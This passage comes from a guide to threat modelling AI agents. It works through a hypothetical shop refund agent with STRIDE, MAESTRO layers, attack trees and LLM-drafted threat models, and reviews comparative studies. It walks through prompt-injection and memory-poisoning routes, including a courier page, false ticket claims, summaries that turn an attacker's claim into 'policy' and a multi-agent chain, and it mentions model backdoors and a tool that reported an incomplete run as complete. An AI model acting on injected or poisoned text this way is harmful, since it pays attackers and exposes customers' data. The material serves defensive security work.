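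Precision was low partly because a few teams listed many categories without describing a threat, and these entries counted as errors. One element team produced 63 incorrect entries, nearly half of its group's total. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall.

An analyst who examines interactions could still miss prompt injection, even though they consider the sender and the receiver together. In the refund agent, the courier's page reaches the model through the gateway. An analyst looking only at the exchange between the gateway and the agent would see two of the shop's own programs, and could forget who wrote the text.

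Both studies used students analysing conventional systems, not AI agents, so their figures are a rough guide to what the refund agent's team could expect. The difficulty of identifying valid repudiation threats seems likely to carry over to agents. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, students reported as many incorrect repudiation threats as correct ones, and Mbaka and Tuma's students also found few valid threats in that category. Hernan and colleagues suggest giving parts of the analysis to people who know the subject, so the shop could give the repudiation questions to whoever handles its payment disputes.

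## Layered models and attack trees for agents

In the STRIDE analysis, a delivery note on a genuine courier page could cost the shop $190 even though no element of the diagram had an obvious fault. A team can look for such attacks by dividing the agent into layers and asking how a problem in one layer could spread to another. The team can also start from the loss and work backwards to what would have to go wrong to cause it.

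### Seven layers, then ten

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) is the best-known layered method for agents. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published in February through the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose AI safety working groups he co-chairs. He considers STRIDE a good starting point, but argues that it leaves out attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and is poorly suited to unpredictable behaviour and interactions between agents.

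| Layer | What belongs there | One threat on Huang's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the pipelines that feed the model | Someone plants false content in material the agent retrieves |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A software library contains malicious code |
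| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one compromised machine to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Logs expose sensitive data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | An attacker evades an AI system that looks for intrusions |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | Someone manipulates the agent into misusing its tools |

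The team sorts the system's components into these layers, lists the threats in each layer and then looks for threats that cross layers. It then rates likelihood and impact, plans its defences, and keeps monitoring once they are in place. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into a container (layer 4) and puts false data into the agent's store (layer 2). The next update trains the model on that data, which corrupts the model (layer 1).

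Huang's lists fit a company that trains models or runs many agents better than they fit the shop. All seven threats in layer 6 concern AI systems that do security work, and the shop has no such systems. Prompt injection appears by name only in a later list of design patterns, not in any layer, although layer 7 includes the similar threats of tool misuse and goal manipulation.

Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June, expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. It follows a reference architecture that the Alliance published the same day. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), layers 1 to 3 of that architecture cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. In version 2, governance, safety,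 monitoring and identity management cut across the other layers; only security and compliance did in version 1. Infrastructure has moved from layer 4 into the first domain, so a threat model that refers to layers by number should give the version.

### Half an hour with the short form

Huang's steps leave most of the details to the team. The open-source MAESTRO playbook, a GitHub project that names no individual authors, supplies them as templates and checklists, in a short and a full form. MAESTRO's *License* describes it as a derivative of OWASP's April 2025 guide to threat modelling for systems with several agents. MAESTRO's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 1.0.0 to 13 February, so the playbook still has seven layers. The *Changelog* also warns that threat numbers from T16 upwards are the project's own. OWASP has since used T16 and T17 itself, so a team using both should write out the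 threat names.

MAESTRO's *Quickstart* divides 30 minutes into five steps. The refund agent's team could go through them as follows.

1. Business context, five minutes. The team notes what the system does, who uses it, what data it handles, which regulations apply and how critical it is. The refund agent handles names and addresses, which the team classes as confidential. Nobody in the room is sure which privacy laws apply, so the team writes "to be determined".
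2. Layer mapping, five minutes. The team assigns each component to a layer, as in the table below.
3. Trust boundaries, five minutes. The team groups components by how far it trusts them and notes what crosses between the groups. It can copy this from the data flow diagram.
4. Top threats, ten minutes. The team picks two or three threats per layer from a checklist and records the attacker, the path, the impact and a severity for each.
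5. Quick mitigations, five minutes. Every high-severity threat gets one control to prevent it and one to detect it.

| Layer | The refund agent's parts | Threats the team picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rented model | Instructions in a ticket or web page; an invented returns rule |
| 2 | Orders and memory | A false claim in a case summary; an old summary with a returns rule the shop has since changed |
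| 3 | The program that builds prompts, the gateway and the tools | Repeated refunds on one order; access to every customer's orders |
| 4 | The shop's servers | Thousands of tickets that overload the agent |
| 5 | Logs | No link between a refund and its ticket |
| 6 | Keys and limits | A key shared with the warehouse; one agent that both judges a claim and pays it |
| 7 | Customers, the courier and the payment company | A former partner who writes as the customer; a courier page with false information |
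| Across layers | | A stranger who uses the agent's authority |

That makes 13 threats, within the 10 to 15 the Quickstart recommends having at the end. Most had already come up in the inventory, the access check or the threat session. The two new ones are the outdated returns rule and the agent's ability to both decide refund claims and pay them. To prevent the second problem, the shop could have an employee confirm larger refunds. Checking a few paid claims each week would help detect errors.

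Ten minutes looks optimistic for a checklist of 27 entries, because a team that considers them all has about 22 seconds for each, including the writing. That could work for a team that already has an inventory and a diagram, but probably not for one starting from nothing. MAESTRO's *Quick Reference*, part of the same playbook, estimates two to four hours for a lightweight analysis, though that version also includes some work on checking code and on the remaining risk. The Quickstart says its result "is not a complete threat model".

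### What the full form would add

The Quick Reference tells teams to go beyond the short form if a system is critical, handles confidential data, faces the public or runs without human approval. The refund agent meets at least three of these conditions. Its confidential data alone calls for a full analysis, which takes two to five days by the playbook's estimate. A system that is public or autonomous but neither critical nor confidential needs one or two days, as does one with several agents. That leaves the short form for a single internal agent that handles nothing sensitive and has a person supervising it, which would rule out most agents with access to email or payments.

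The full process in the MAESTRO playbook has ten phases: business context, architecture, threat actors, trust boundaries, asset flows, threat identification, mitigation planning, code validation, residual risk and the final report. The shop would learn things from several of these phases that it could not learn in the half hour.

In the threat actor phase, the team assesses what each kind of attacker wants, can do and can reach. At the shop, this would point the team to warehouse employees, who don't need prompt injection because their software already has the key used to pay refunds. The asset flow phase follows a piece of data from its creation to its deletion. A customer's address starts in the order, enters the prompt and may end up in a log and a case summary. If the customer asks the shop to delete their data, deleting only the order record would leave the other copies in place.

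In code validation, someone looks for the code or configuration that implements each planned control and classifies the control as implemented, partly implemented or missing. In this phase, someone would check the assumption on the refund agent's page that the payment system enforces the $200 limit. If the team cannot see the code, as with a supplier's product, it has to treat the controls as planned rather than implemented unless the supplier or an auditor provides evidence that they exist.

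The team then works out how much risk remains. It records whether the shop has reduced each risk to an acceptable level, accepted it, passed it to someone else or postponed it. Every accepted or postponed risk needs a named owner, preferably on the business side, and a review date, monthly for critical risks and quarterly for high ones. This is useful for the refund agent because some customers will always lie successfully, and the product owner has to decide how much the shop is willing to lose to them.

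The full form also has seven patterns for threats that cross layers, such as a hallucination that gets stored as knowledge and later leads to a wrong tool call. The MAESTRO guide for single agents cuts these to four. It drops the pattern closest to the shop's path from memory to refund, in which data poisoning leads to an agent's action and then spreads, so the shop's team should put that pattern back. The guide also warns that a single agent may handle several requests at once. If a customer sends two tickets about one order in the same second, two runs of the refund agent could both read the order as unrefunded and both pay.

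### Working backwards from the loss

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and splits it into the conditions that would achieve it. Conditions joined by AND must all hold, while any one of those joined by OR is enough. The team keeps splitting until each condition is concrete enough to check.

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026), a security consultant who sells assessments based on this approach, argues that the hard part of building an attack tree is choosing the goal. He finds that a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to a vague tree, so he writes each goal as a sentence that says who wants what and why. For the shop, one goal might be, "As a customer whose parcel arrived, I want a refund for it, so that I keep both the goods and the money." He also treats the agent as a possible adversary, because it could go wrong by itself or an outsider could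 turn it against its user. He thinks teams tend to forget the second case. The "never do" entry on the agent's page is another good source of goals.

Here is a tree for "refund paid to an attacker", limited to parcels that the attacker falsely reports as lost.

- **Goal: the shop refunds a parcel that arrived.** All three conditions below must hold (AND).
  - The attacker has a paid order.
  - The agent requests the refund. Any one of these is enough (OR).
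    - The agent believes a lie in the ticket and checks nothing.
    - A fetched page says that the parcel is lost or tells the agent to pay.
    - A note in memory leads the agent to skip the tracking check. This takes four things (AND).
      - In an earlier ticket, the attacker claims that the shop refunds this courier's lost parcels without checking.
      - The agent copies the claim into its case summary.
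      - A later session loads the summary.
      - The model treats the claim as shop policy.
  - Nothing outside the model stops the payment. This takes two things (AND).
    - The amount is no more than $200.
    - Neither a person nor the gateway confirms that the parcel is missing.

The tree shows which fixes block the most routes. Deleting old summaries would interfere with the memory path, but the attacker could still lie in a ticket or use a web page. If the gateway got the tracking status directly from the courier and refused to pay for delivered parcels, it would block all three routes. The attacker could then claim that the parcel arrived but the coat was torn, which a tracking check can't disprove. The tree needs more branches to cover damaged goods, forged payment notices and misuse of the warehouse key.

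Some teams add probabilities to the tree. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities. Four conditions that each hold half the time would give an attacker a one-in-16 chance per attempt, but 20 independent attempts would give about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Tickets are free to send, so a team that estimates the odds also has to limit the number of attempts. Most teams have no data for such estimates, and the tree is useful without them.

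### When every part works

A review that checks each part separately can miss the memory path, just as it can miss the delivery note on the courier's page. The ticket comes from a real customer, the memory returns the summary unaltered, and the refund is within the limit.

The summary loses track of who made the claim. "The customer says that the shop refunds lost parcels without checking" becomes "the shop refunds lost parcels without checking". Someone can notice this only by following the claim from one session to the next and asking at each step who wrote it.

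Schneider thinks an attack like EchoLeak "looks compliant" if a team applies STRIDE to each component, but not if it applies STRIDE to the whole path. He therefore recommends adding path analysis to conventional threat modelling rather than replacing it.

Schneider looks for attack paths by following an attacker's text through five zones: inputs, planning, tool use, memory and communication between agents. At each step, the team asks what could go wrong, what would prevent it and what happens if that control fails. The team draws attack trees only for the most serious paths, then tries to defeat its own controls. Schneider wants at least two independent controls at every high-priority point in a tree. At the end, the team uses MAESTRO to check that it has not missed a layer.

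One of his scenarios shows a risk for a shop that plans to split its agent into several. A customer hides instructions in a support request. The agent that sorts requests passes them to a second agent that looks up information, which passes them to a third that changes accounts. The third agent trusts the other two and makes an unauthorised change, but in the log all three appear to have worked normally.

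An attack tree also records why a control exists. Schneider gives the example of pinning, where a program stores a fingerprint of a tool's description and refuses to use the tool if the description changes. AIUC-1, a standard against which independent auditors certify AI agents, mentions pinning but does not require it by default. Someone cutting a company's controls to match the standard could therefore remove it, unless the tree shows which attack it helps block. Pinning does not fully block the attack, because a supplier can change what a tool does without changing its description.

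### What the case studies show

Published applications of these methods show that people can carry them out, but are much weaker evidence that the results are complete or correct.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, built attack trees for a medical system in which a language-model agent answers questions using patient records. They had already analysed the system with STRIDE, but found the resulting threats too abstract to rate. They then chose three goals for an attacker: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and disrupting access. For lack of space, the paper covers only interference with procedures.

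That tree has five main branches, including prompt injection, hijacked sessions and tampering with the model. An attacker can poison the model only if they have access to the training data, the model is retrained on a schedule and filtering is weak, so a hospital that never retrains its model can rule out this attack. The analysis also showed that indirect prompt injection and a poisoned knowledge base both depend on outside content that nobody cleans, so a single fix could address both.

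Nagaraja and Bahsi derived four risks from the tree and scored each by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored 20, and mixing up two patients' information scored 9. They based likelihood on the easiest path, which for misdiagnosis was direct prompt injection. This is sensible because an attacker would choose the same path, but they note that the score could change once the hospital closes it. The scores are their own judgements about a representative design, and they leave validation by doctors and security practitioners to future work. They also assumed that data flows within a trust boundary were secure, so the tree may omit some insider attacks.

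Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built a working agent that monitors network traffic, matched ten threats to MAESTRO's layers and staged two of them against it. In one test, they replayed traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The interval between updates to the agent's dashboard rose from seven or eight seconds to more than 13, although the paper elsewhere describes the increase as about 13-fold. In the other test, they manually added 20 false reports of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent responded by recording traffic for longer, which produced a huge file and slowed its analysis.

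The second test illustrates well how bad data in one layer can exhaust resources in another. But because the researchers edited the file themselves, the test doesn't show how an attacker would get access to it. Flooding a system with traffic and corrupting its records are familiar attacks that a team could have thought of without MAESTRO. Zambare and colleagues did not try another method on the same agent, so they go too far in concluding that the tests confirm the value of the layers.

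*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program, developed at AWS, that builds attack trees automatically. It reads an application's source code, proposes threats and uses language models to build a tree for each. It then matches the steps to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and suggests defences. Across seven sample applications it produced an average of 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application. A run took about nine minutes and cost $7.78.

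A panel of language models rated the output on a scale from 0 to 1. Threats scored 0.63, trees 0.64 and defences 0.68, but the panel considered only 29% of the matches to ATT&CK defensible. Leo and colleagues also gave the whole task to the same model in a single request, which cost $1.33. The single request found far fewer steps, 87 on average, but scored higher overall, at 0.68 against 0.63. The elaborate version scored slightly higher only on the quality of the trees.

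These scores measure how plausible the output looks to other language models. A second judge from a different model family mostly agreed with the panel, which supports the consistency of the ratings but cannot rule out blind spots that both families share. Nobody had a list of the applications' real threats, so the study couldn't measure how many the program missed. The program also builds each tree separately, so it could miss a threat that arises only when two attacks combine. Its probabilities deserve particular caution because they depend partly on the matching to ATT&CK, which often failed.

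### Do the layers find anything new?

Sceptics can argue that MAESTRO mostly gives new names to known threats. The playbook's reference card lends this some support, since it fits both prompt injection and the confused deputy into STRIDE's categories. Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* anticipates impatience with "yet another framework" and responds with Huang's list of gaps in older methods. Its author is a friend of Huang's and has contributed to his books.

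The layers are not easy to apply consistently either. Zambare and colleagues place manipulation of the agent's memory mainly in layer 1 in one table and in layer 3 in another, and they move supply chain compromise from layer 6 to layer 2. Since three researchers placed the same threats differently within one paper, a product team should not spend its half hour assigning threats to layers.

Defenders reply that older methods look at the wrong things. The security firm Bishop Fox argues in *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) that STRIDE relies on components having fixed roles, while an agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. The firm expects teams to use both methods. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, a practitioner admits that most teams he has worked with read the framework, agreed with it and went back to their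 usual code scanners. He says those scanners can detect a database connection but not a chain of prompt injections, and he has built MAESTRO's categories into his own scanner. His complaint about code scanners is fair, but it doesn't show that people using a diagram and STRIDE would miss the same threats.

MAESTRO's *Overview* says that layered analysis "will surface threats that traditional methodologies miss" in almost any system more complex than a simple call to a model. Testing that would require giving comparable teams the same agent, some with the layers and some without, and counting the threats each team found. None of the case studies did this. Until someone does, Schneider's use of the layers as a final check seems about right. For the refund agent, that means spending more time on the attack tree and then a few minutes on servers and logs, which a team focused on tickets and refunds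 could easily forget.

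## Drafting the threat model with a language model

The fuller methods are slow mainly because someone has to write an answer to every item on a long list. The refund agent's 60 STRIDE pairs would take about five hours, and the full MAESTRO process would take two to five days. A language model can write a first draft in minutes for a few dollars, and the team can then correct it.

Small companies may benefit most from drafting with a language model. Grofsky (2025), who built a drafting tool called AegisShield, argues that many organisations end up with incomplete assessments because existing frameworks are complex, expensive and require specialised staff. He compared more than 8,000 threats from his tool with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies, and found the generated ones easier to read and similar in meaning. However, a readable threat can still be wrong, and it is hard to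 tell from overall similarity which of the experts' threats the tool missed.

### From documents to a draft

The work has five stages, though some tools combine them.

1. **Gather documents.** For the refund agent, these are the one-page description, the configuration, the code that builds prompts and any earlier threat model. More material usually helps. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, raised their tool's coverage of known flaws from 73.0% to 85.7% by adding project documentation to a diagram.
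2. **Build the system description.** The model lists the outside parties, processes, data stores and flows, and writes them as text that another program turns into a diagram. The team should correct the diagram before going on, because every later stage depends on it.
3. **Generate threats by category.** The tool sends the model the description with a set of categories, such as STRIDE, and asks what could go wrong with each element. It may also add entries from a catalogue of known attacks.
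4. **Remove duplicates and errors.** A second request can ask a model to merge repeated threats and delete any that do not fit the system. The second model may share the first one's blind spots, so it is better to use ordinary code for whatever code can check, such as whether every component in the threat table also appears in the diagram.
5. **Review the result.** People who know the system correct the draft and add what is missing.

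Older tools already automate part of the third stage. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool can match categories to elements, but its rules can only produce sentences such as "User can be spoofed". Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, contrast this with a language model's output for a system that uses facial recognition. The model described an attacker who gets past the login with a good photograph or video of the user. A developer can act on that description without first working out what spoofing would mean in this system.

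### How GitLab does it

GitLab, which makes a platform for writing and releasing software, has its staff draft threat models with a language model. Its *Threat Modeling HowTo* describes the Threat Model Agent, an assistant that follows PASTA (a formal method built around simulated attacks) and sorts threats by STRIDE category.

An employee opens a chat in the repository that holds the company's threat models and states a goal, such as a threat model for a new feature. The agent asks structured questions about the feature, then drafts a data flow diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data. The employee must confirm each threat before it goes into the document, and can challenge assumptions or add context in the same chat. The agent can also score the document against a 22-point checklist and list the most important gaps.

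Once the employee agrees, the agent saves the work as a draft merge request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the repository. GitLab advises staff to do this early because a chat can time out without warning.

The feature team reviews the draft first. It compares the diagram with how the feature works, removes false positives and adds threats that the agent missed. The author then asks the application security team to review the finished document. GitLab says this second review does not replace the first. Each threat should also get its own tracked task with an owner and a due date, which addresses the weak follow-up in the Dutch organisations.

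This order is useful because the feature team can spot a wrong arrow in the diagram more easily than a security specialist who has never seen the code. The specialist then doesn't have to spend time analysing an inaccurate diagram. GitLab also warns against diagrams that are correct but too simple. One of its examples has a single arrow showing that a component "talks to" GitLab, which suggests few threats. For the refund agent, an arrow from "agent" to "shop systems" would hide the boundary between the model and the gateway that holds the keys.

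The checklist mostly covers the document's form, so a threat model could pass all 22 points and still describe the wrong system. GitLab tells staff to choose at least Opus 5, an Anthropic model, because smaller models give noticeably weaker coverage. It publishes no figures on coverage or on how long the reviews take.

### STRIDE GPT and TITO

A team without its own assistant can use a public tool such as *STRIDE GPT*, which can work from a written description, a diagram or a codebase. With a description, it makes a single request to a language model. With a codebase, it uses one model call to divide the code into subsystems, has an agent explore each one, and makes a final pass to look for threats that involve several. A setting for agentic applications adds OWASP's Top 10 and looks for features such as persistent memory or MCP tools. The user can correct the generated diagram and have the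 tool treat it as the authoritative description in later prompts.

The refund agent's team could use the description mode during design, when there is no code yet, and the codebase mode before release. The two modes have different gaps. The code would show that the program loads old case summaries into every prompt, even if the description left that out. But it probably wouldn't show that the warehouse uses the same key, because the warehouse software is in another repository.

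TITO starts from code and is meant to run again whenever the code changes. According to *TITO*'s project page, it produces a threat model without hand-drawn diagrams. Its developer writes in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that it can scan every pull request (GitHub's name for a merge request). It compares the threats before and after the change, posts only the new or altered ones as a comment, and can block the change if a threat is severe enough. If someone at the shop gave the refund agent a tool for issuing vouchers, any new threats would appear in a comment while that person was still working on the change.

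TITO has a similar purpose but does not seem to use a language model by default. According to the article, it uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, and it needs no API key and sends no data off the user's machine. It should therefore be cheap to run on every change. On a sample agent with five tools, a scan took about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The article does not report how many threats TITO missed or how many of the nine were false alarms.

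TITO concentrates on MAESTRO's first three layers, so a team still has to consider its servers, its logs and its customers separately. It also runs a new scan only when the team's own repository changes, so it would not run one if an MCP supplier altered a tool on its own server.

A drafting tool can itself be a security risk. Until version 0.20, STRIDE GPT's agent could read the hidden folders where version-control software keeps its records, and automated build systems sometimes leave access tokens there. The agent also reads anything outside contributors have written in the code, so a team should put the agent through the same access check as the refund agent. Unless the team runs a model locally, the code or description also goes to the model's supplier.

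### Three errors in a draft for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's developer gives a drafting tool a short description of the refund agent and its five tools. The draft has a neat diagram and a long table of threats.

The diagram includes a fraud-checking service between the gateway and the payment company. The shop has no such service, but a model could easily add one because many payment systems include it. The draft then marks repeated refunds as handled by the fraud check, so a reviewer who reads only the open threats would miss the problem. An invented control like this can hide a real threat, which is worse than an invented component that adds a false threat and wastes a few minutes.

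Another row lists the threat that attackers may gain unauthorised access to customer data and recommends encryption and strong passwords, which would apply to almost any online shop. Verreydt and colleagues found similar entries in the output of ChatGPT and STRIDE GPT, such as routine advice to limit and log login attempts, and described them as "mindlessly repeating common security knowledge". They consider a threat description useful if it identifies the design flaw and proposes a fix, argues why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand. A useful version of the row would describe how a stranger's ticket can make `look_up_order` return the neighbours' addresses because the tool's key gives access to every order, and would recommend limiting the lookup to the order that matches the ticket.

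The third error is that the draft never mentions the agent's memory. The developer listed the agent's tools, and the memory is not a tool, so it is missing from the description, the diagram and the threats. The path from memory to refund is therefore missing too. The draft is internally consistent, so checking the threats one by one would not reveal the gap.

A fault in STRIDE GPT shows that a tool can cause such an omission even when its input is complete. An earlier version planned each analysis by giving the model a sample of file names in alphabetical order, so one large folder could fill the whole sample. When the tool analysed crAPI, an OWASP test application with six services, it left two of them out of the plan but reported the run as complete. Version 0.20 samples from every folder and lists any subsystem it skipped. Before recording a threat, it also checks any code quoted as evidence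 against the source file. This prevents invented quotations, but the model can still draw a wrong conclusion from real code.

### How good are the drafts?

The broadest comparison with people is a benchmark by Van Landuyt, Mollaeefar and colleagues (2026), *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They used six tools to generate 56 threat models for two complex applications involving biometric authentication, then compared these with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, particularly at finding the threats that experts found. How a tool prompted its model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability.

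Van Landuyt and colleagues matched the threats automatically, using software that compares the meaning of sentences. This makes the benchmark easy to repeat, but the software may fail to match two descriptions of the same threat, and it can't match a valid threat that none of the people thought of. The models are also about a year old or more, so current ones may well do better. But prompting had a similar effect, so a team can't count on a newer model to fix a poor tool. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* similarly concludes that the drafts lack the depth and reliability of experts' models but can help testers find key risks earlier.

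In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) asked whether extra training on cybersecurity or telecommunications helps language models with threat modelling. They tested eight small models in 52 configurations. Each model received descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and had to choose the STRIDE categories that applied. The main measure was an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reduced by the share of unusable answers.

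The best score was 68.75%, from a general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B. The cybersecurity version of that model reached 64.71% at best, and the specially trained models did not consistently score higher than their general counterparts. With random variation switched off, the general-purpose Llama model scored from 48.78% to 68.75%, depending on whether the prompt included worked examples and used the model's standard chat format. Some answers contradicted themselves or included invented categories, and none indicated uncertainty.

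These scores are weak evidence of how well a leading model would draft the refund agent's threat model, because the largest model tested had only eight billion parameters and the task was to sort threats that someone had already found. With only six threats, changing a few labels could also change the ranking. But the variation between prompts is a good reason to test a prompt on a system whose threats the team already knows, and to keep the prompt unchanged afterwards. Shostack warns on the Shostack + Friends Blog that trivial changes in wording can alter a model's output dramatically, and that building tests to manage this is "not a small investment".

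The threat descriptions came from an earlier study, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), which used larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Pourhanifeh and colleagues, those models sometimes misidentified whose viewpoint a threat described and had difficulty with secondary threats. Eavesdropping, for example, discloses information, but an attacker can then replay the captured traffic to spoof or tamper. In the refund agent, a leaked order number could similarly help someone pose as the customer in a later ticket. For each serious threat, a reviewer should therefore ask what the attacker could do next.

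### What the review involves and costs

The reviewer has to compare the draft with the system as well as read it for mistakes. That takes four checks:

- Every component in the diagram exists, and everything in the tool inventory, including the memory, appears in the diagram.
- Each threat gives an actor, a path through named tools and a harm.
- Someone has found every control that the draft relies on in the code or configuration.
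- The threats that the team already knows about are there. If the draft lacks the attack from memory to refund, it probably lacks others.

The time saved depends on how many threats the tool generates. Suppose it generates one for each of the refund agent's 60 pairs, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each threat. The review takes two hours, compared with the five that the team would need to do the analysis itself. If the tool generates three threats per pair, the review takes six hours, which is longer than the team's own analysis. Neither review time includes correcting the diagram or looking for missing threats.

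Long lists of fixes also take a long time to review. For one moderately complex agent, TITO generated 204 recommendations, which would take almost three and a half hours to read at one minute each. TITO ranks them by how many threats each one deals with, so the team can start at the top. The team could also ask a drafting tool for at most two threats per element and request more only where the agent handles money or addresses.

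A long draft can look better than it is. In one configuration, a model with only one billion parameters that Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested found every correct category (100% recall). It did so by selecting 29 of the 30 possible labels in its usable answers, and more than half of those labels were wrong.

### Does the team learn less?

Writing a threat model teaches people about their own system, and a team that receives a finished draft may miss that learning. The Dutch interviews and Scandariato and colleagues' study of students both suggested that people learn this way, so the concern is plausible, but neither study involved a language model. No experiment seems to have compared what developers learn by writing a threat model with what they learn by correcting one.

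The loss would also make the review less reliable. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack criticises a model's threat analysis as "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". A developer who has never worked through a threat model may not notice that the memory is missing, and will find it easy to approve a confidently worded table. Shostack also objects that the analysis starts with assets and attackers instead of his four questions, but this is a weaker complaint, since Microsoft's guidance also starts with assets.

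A team that would otherwise do no threat modelling can still learn something from a draft. GitLab's agent answers questions about STRIDE categories and how to choose the scope of a threat model, and it gives users a draft to start from. Users also confirm each threat separately, which makes them think about it unless they simply click through the list.

The shop can keep most of the discussion by holding its one-hour session before anyone opens the draft, then comparing the team's list of threats with the draft's. A threat that appears only in the draft, such as a forged message from the payment company, is one the team missed. If the threat from a former partner came up only in the session, the developer can add to the description that tickets may come from people pretending to be customers, and run the tool again.

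## What comparative studies show each method catching

To measure a threat-modelling method's recall and precision, researchers need a system whose threats they already know. To compare two methods fairly, they also need to use the same information and about the same effort for each. Four studies meet some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

### Three AI methods on one email system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested methods designed for AI on a real system at a small company. They searched the literature, narrowed 337 papers down to eight and chose three methods:

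- the AI-as-a-Service framework, which sorts a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group;
- ADMIn, which looks for known attacks on datasets, models and inputs;
- ThreatFinderAI, a program in which analysts add AI parts such as prompts to a data flow diagram and get suggested threats from public catalogues.

The company's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, then writes market reports for them. Like the refund agent, it takes in text from outsiders and handles customers' data. The researchers applied each method to the four processes that use a language model and to the 11 data flows around them. They then matched the results to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is separate from the agentic Top 10 and covers language-model software in general.

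ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI flagged prompt injection in all four processes, while the AI-as-a-Service framework flagged it in none. All three methods found ways to leak sensitive information and to poison data. They also found that an attacker could overload the two processes that handle PDFs and write reports.

The coverage table lists no process or data flow under any method for five other categories: supply chain vulnerabilities, excessive agency, improper handling of the model's output, leaked system prompts and misinformation. The text sometimes calls support for such categories "limited", but it also says that no method found a threat of excessive agency and that none can represent supply-chain parts such as third-party libraries. It is therefore safer to assume that no method covered any of the five. The tenth category, which concerns a particular kind of document search, did not apply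 to the system.

The AI-as-a-Service framework failed on prompt injection partly because of how its threats are labelled. Its list includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates outside input to change a model's behaviour. These are close to prompt injection, but the researchers left a threat unmatched whenever the correspondence was unclear, so other scorers might have given the framework some credit. Even so, the word "evasion" is less likely than "prompt injection" to make a developer think of an email containing instructions.

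The result for excessive agency matters more for agents. Excessive agency means giving a system more power than its task needs, or letting it act without enough checking. The refund agent has both problems, since its key opens every order and nobody approves its payments. The three methods mainly cover attacks against data, models and inputs, with less on what the system can do afterwards. A tool inventory covers this directly, so it would probably have helped here, although nobody filled one in for the email system.

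Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods based on a report that described each method, its results and how much of OWASP's list it had covered. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every question, including the one about the effort of regular use. The staff hadn't used any of the methods, so they could only guess at the effort, and the coverage results may have influenced their other answers.

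Their comments are more informative than their scores. One person called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To adopt any of the methods, the team wanted checklists or similar templates, a short training session, clear owners for each task, and a link to its ticketing system. These requests are mostly about fitting the work into an ordinary week, and a one-page description with named owners would meet several of them.

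The study covers only one system, and the researchers applied the methods themselves. They counted a category as covered if a method raised a matching threat, however vague, and gave no figures for wrong threats or time spent. The results can show that a method misses a category, but not how well it handles the categories it covers.

### Seventy known flaws

Adamov and colleagues used two applications with deliberate flaws, made for practising security testing, so they didn't have to decide what the real threats were. AzureGoat, a web application on Microsoft's cloud, has seven known flaws. VulnBank, a banking application, has 63, including ten in its AI customer-support feature. The researchers kept the lists of flaws out of the threat modelling and used them only for scoring.

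The researchers compared Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool with ThreMoLIA, which they developed themselves. Microsoft's tool relies on a fixed library of STRIDE threats, so it produces the same result every time but cannot report kinds of flaws that the library lacks. ThreMoLIA sends a language model the diagram, other documents and material from threat catalogues, including STRIDE, OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. It then uses a language model to remove threats that appear to be invented.

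An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it possible. The table shows how many flaws each program covered.

| Program and input | AzureGoat (7 flaws) | VulnBank (63 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool, with diagrams and a description | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, with the same material | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation added | Not needed | 54 |
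| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation added | Not needed | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, with the last two results merged | Not needed | 58 |

When both tools worked from the same material, ThreMoLIA found 53 flaws and Microsoft's tool found 39. ThreMoLIA's lead is about twice as large in the headline result, 65 of 70 flaws to 39. But the 65 includes the merged result for VulnBank, and Microsoft's tool had only one run on each application and no extra documentation.

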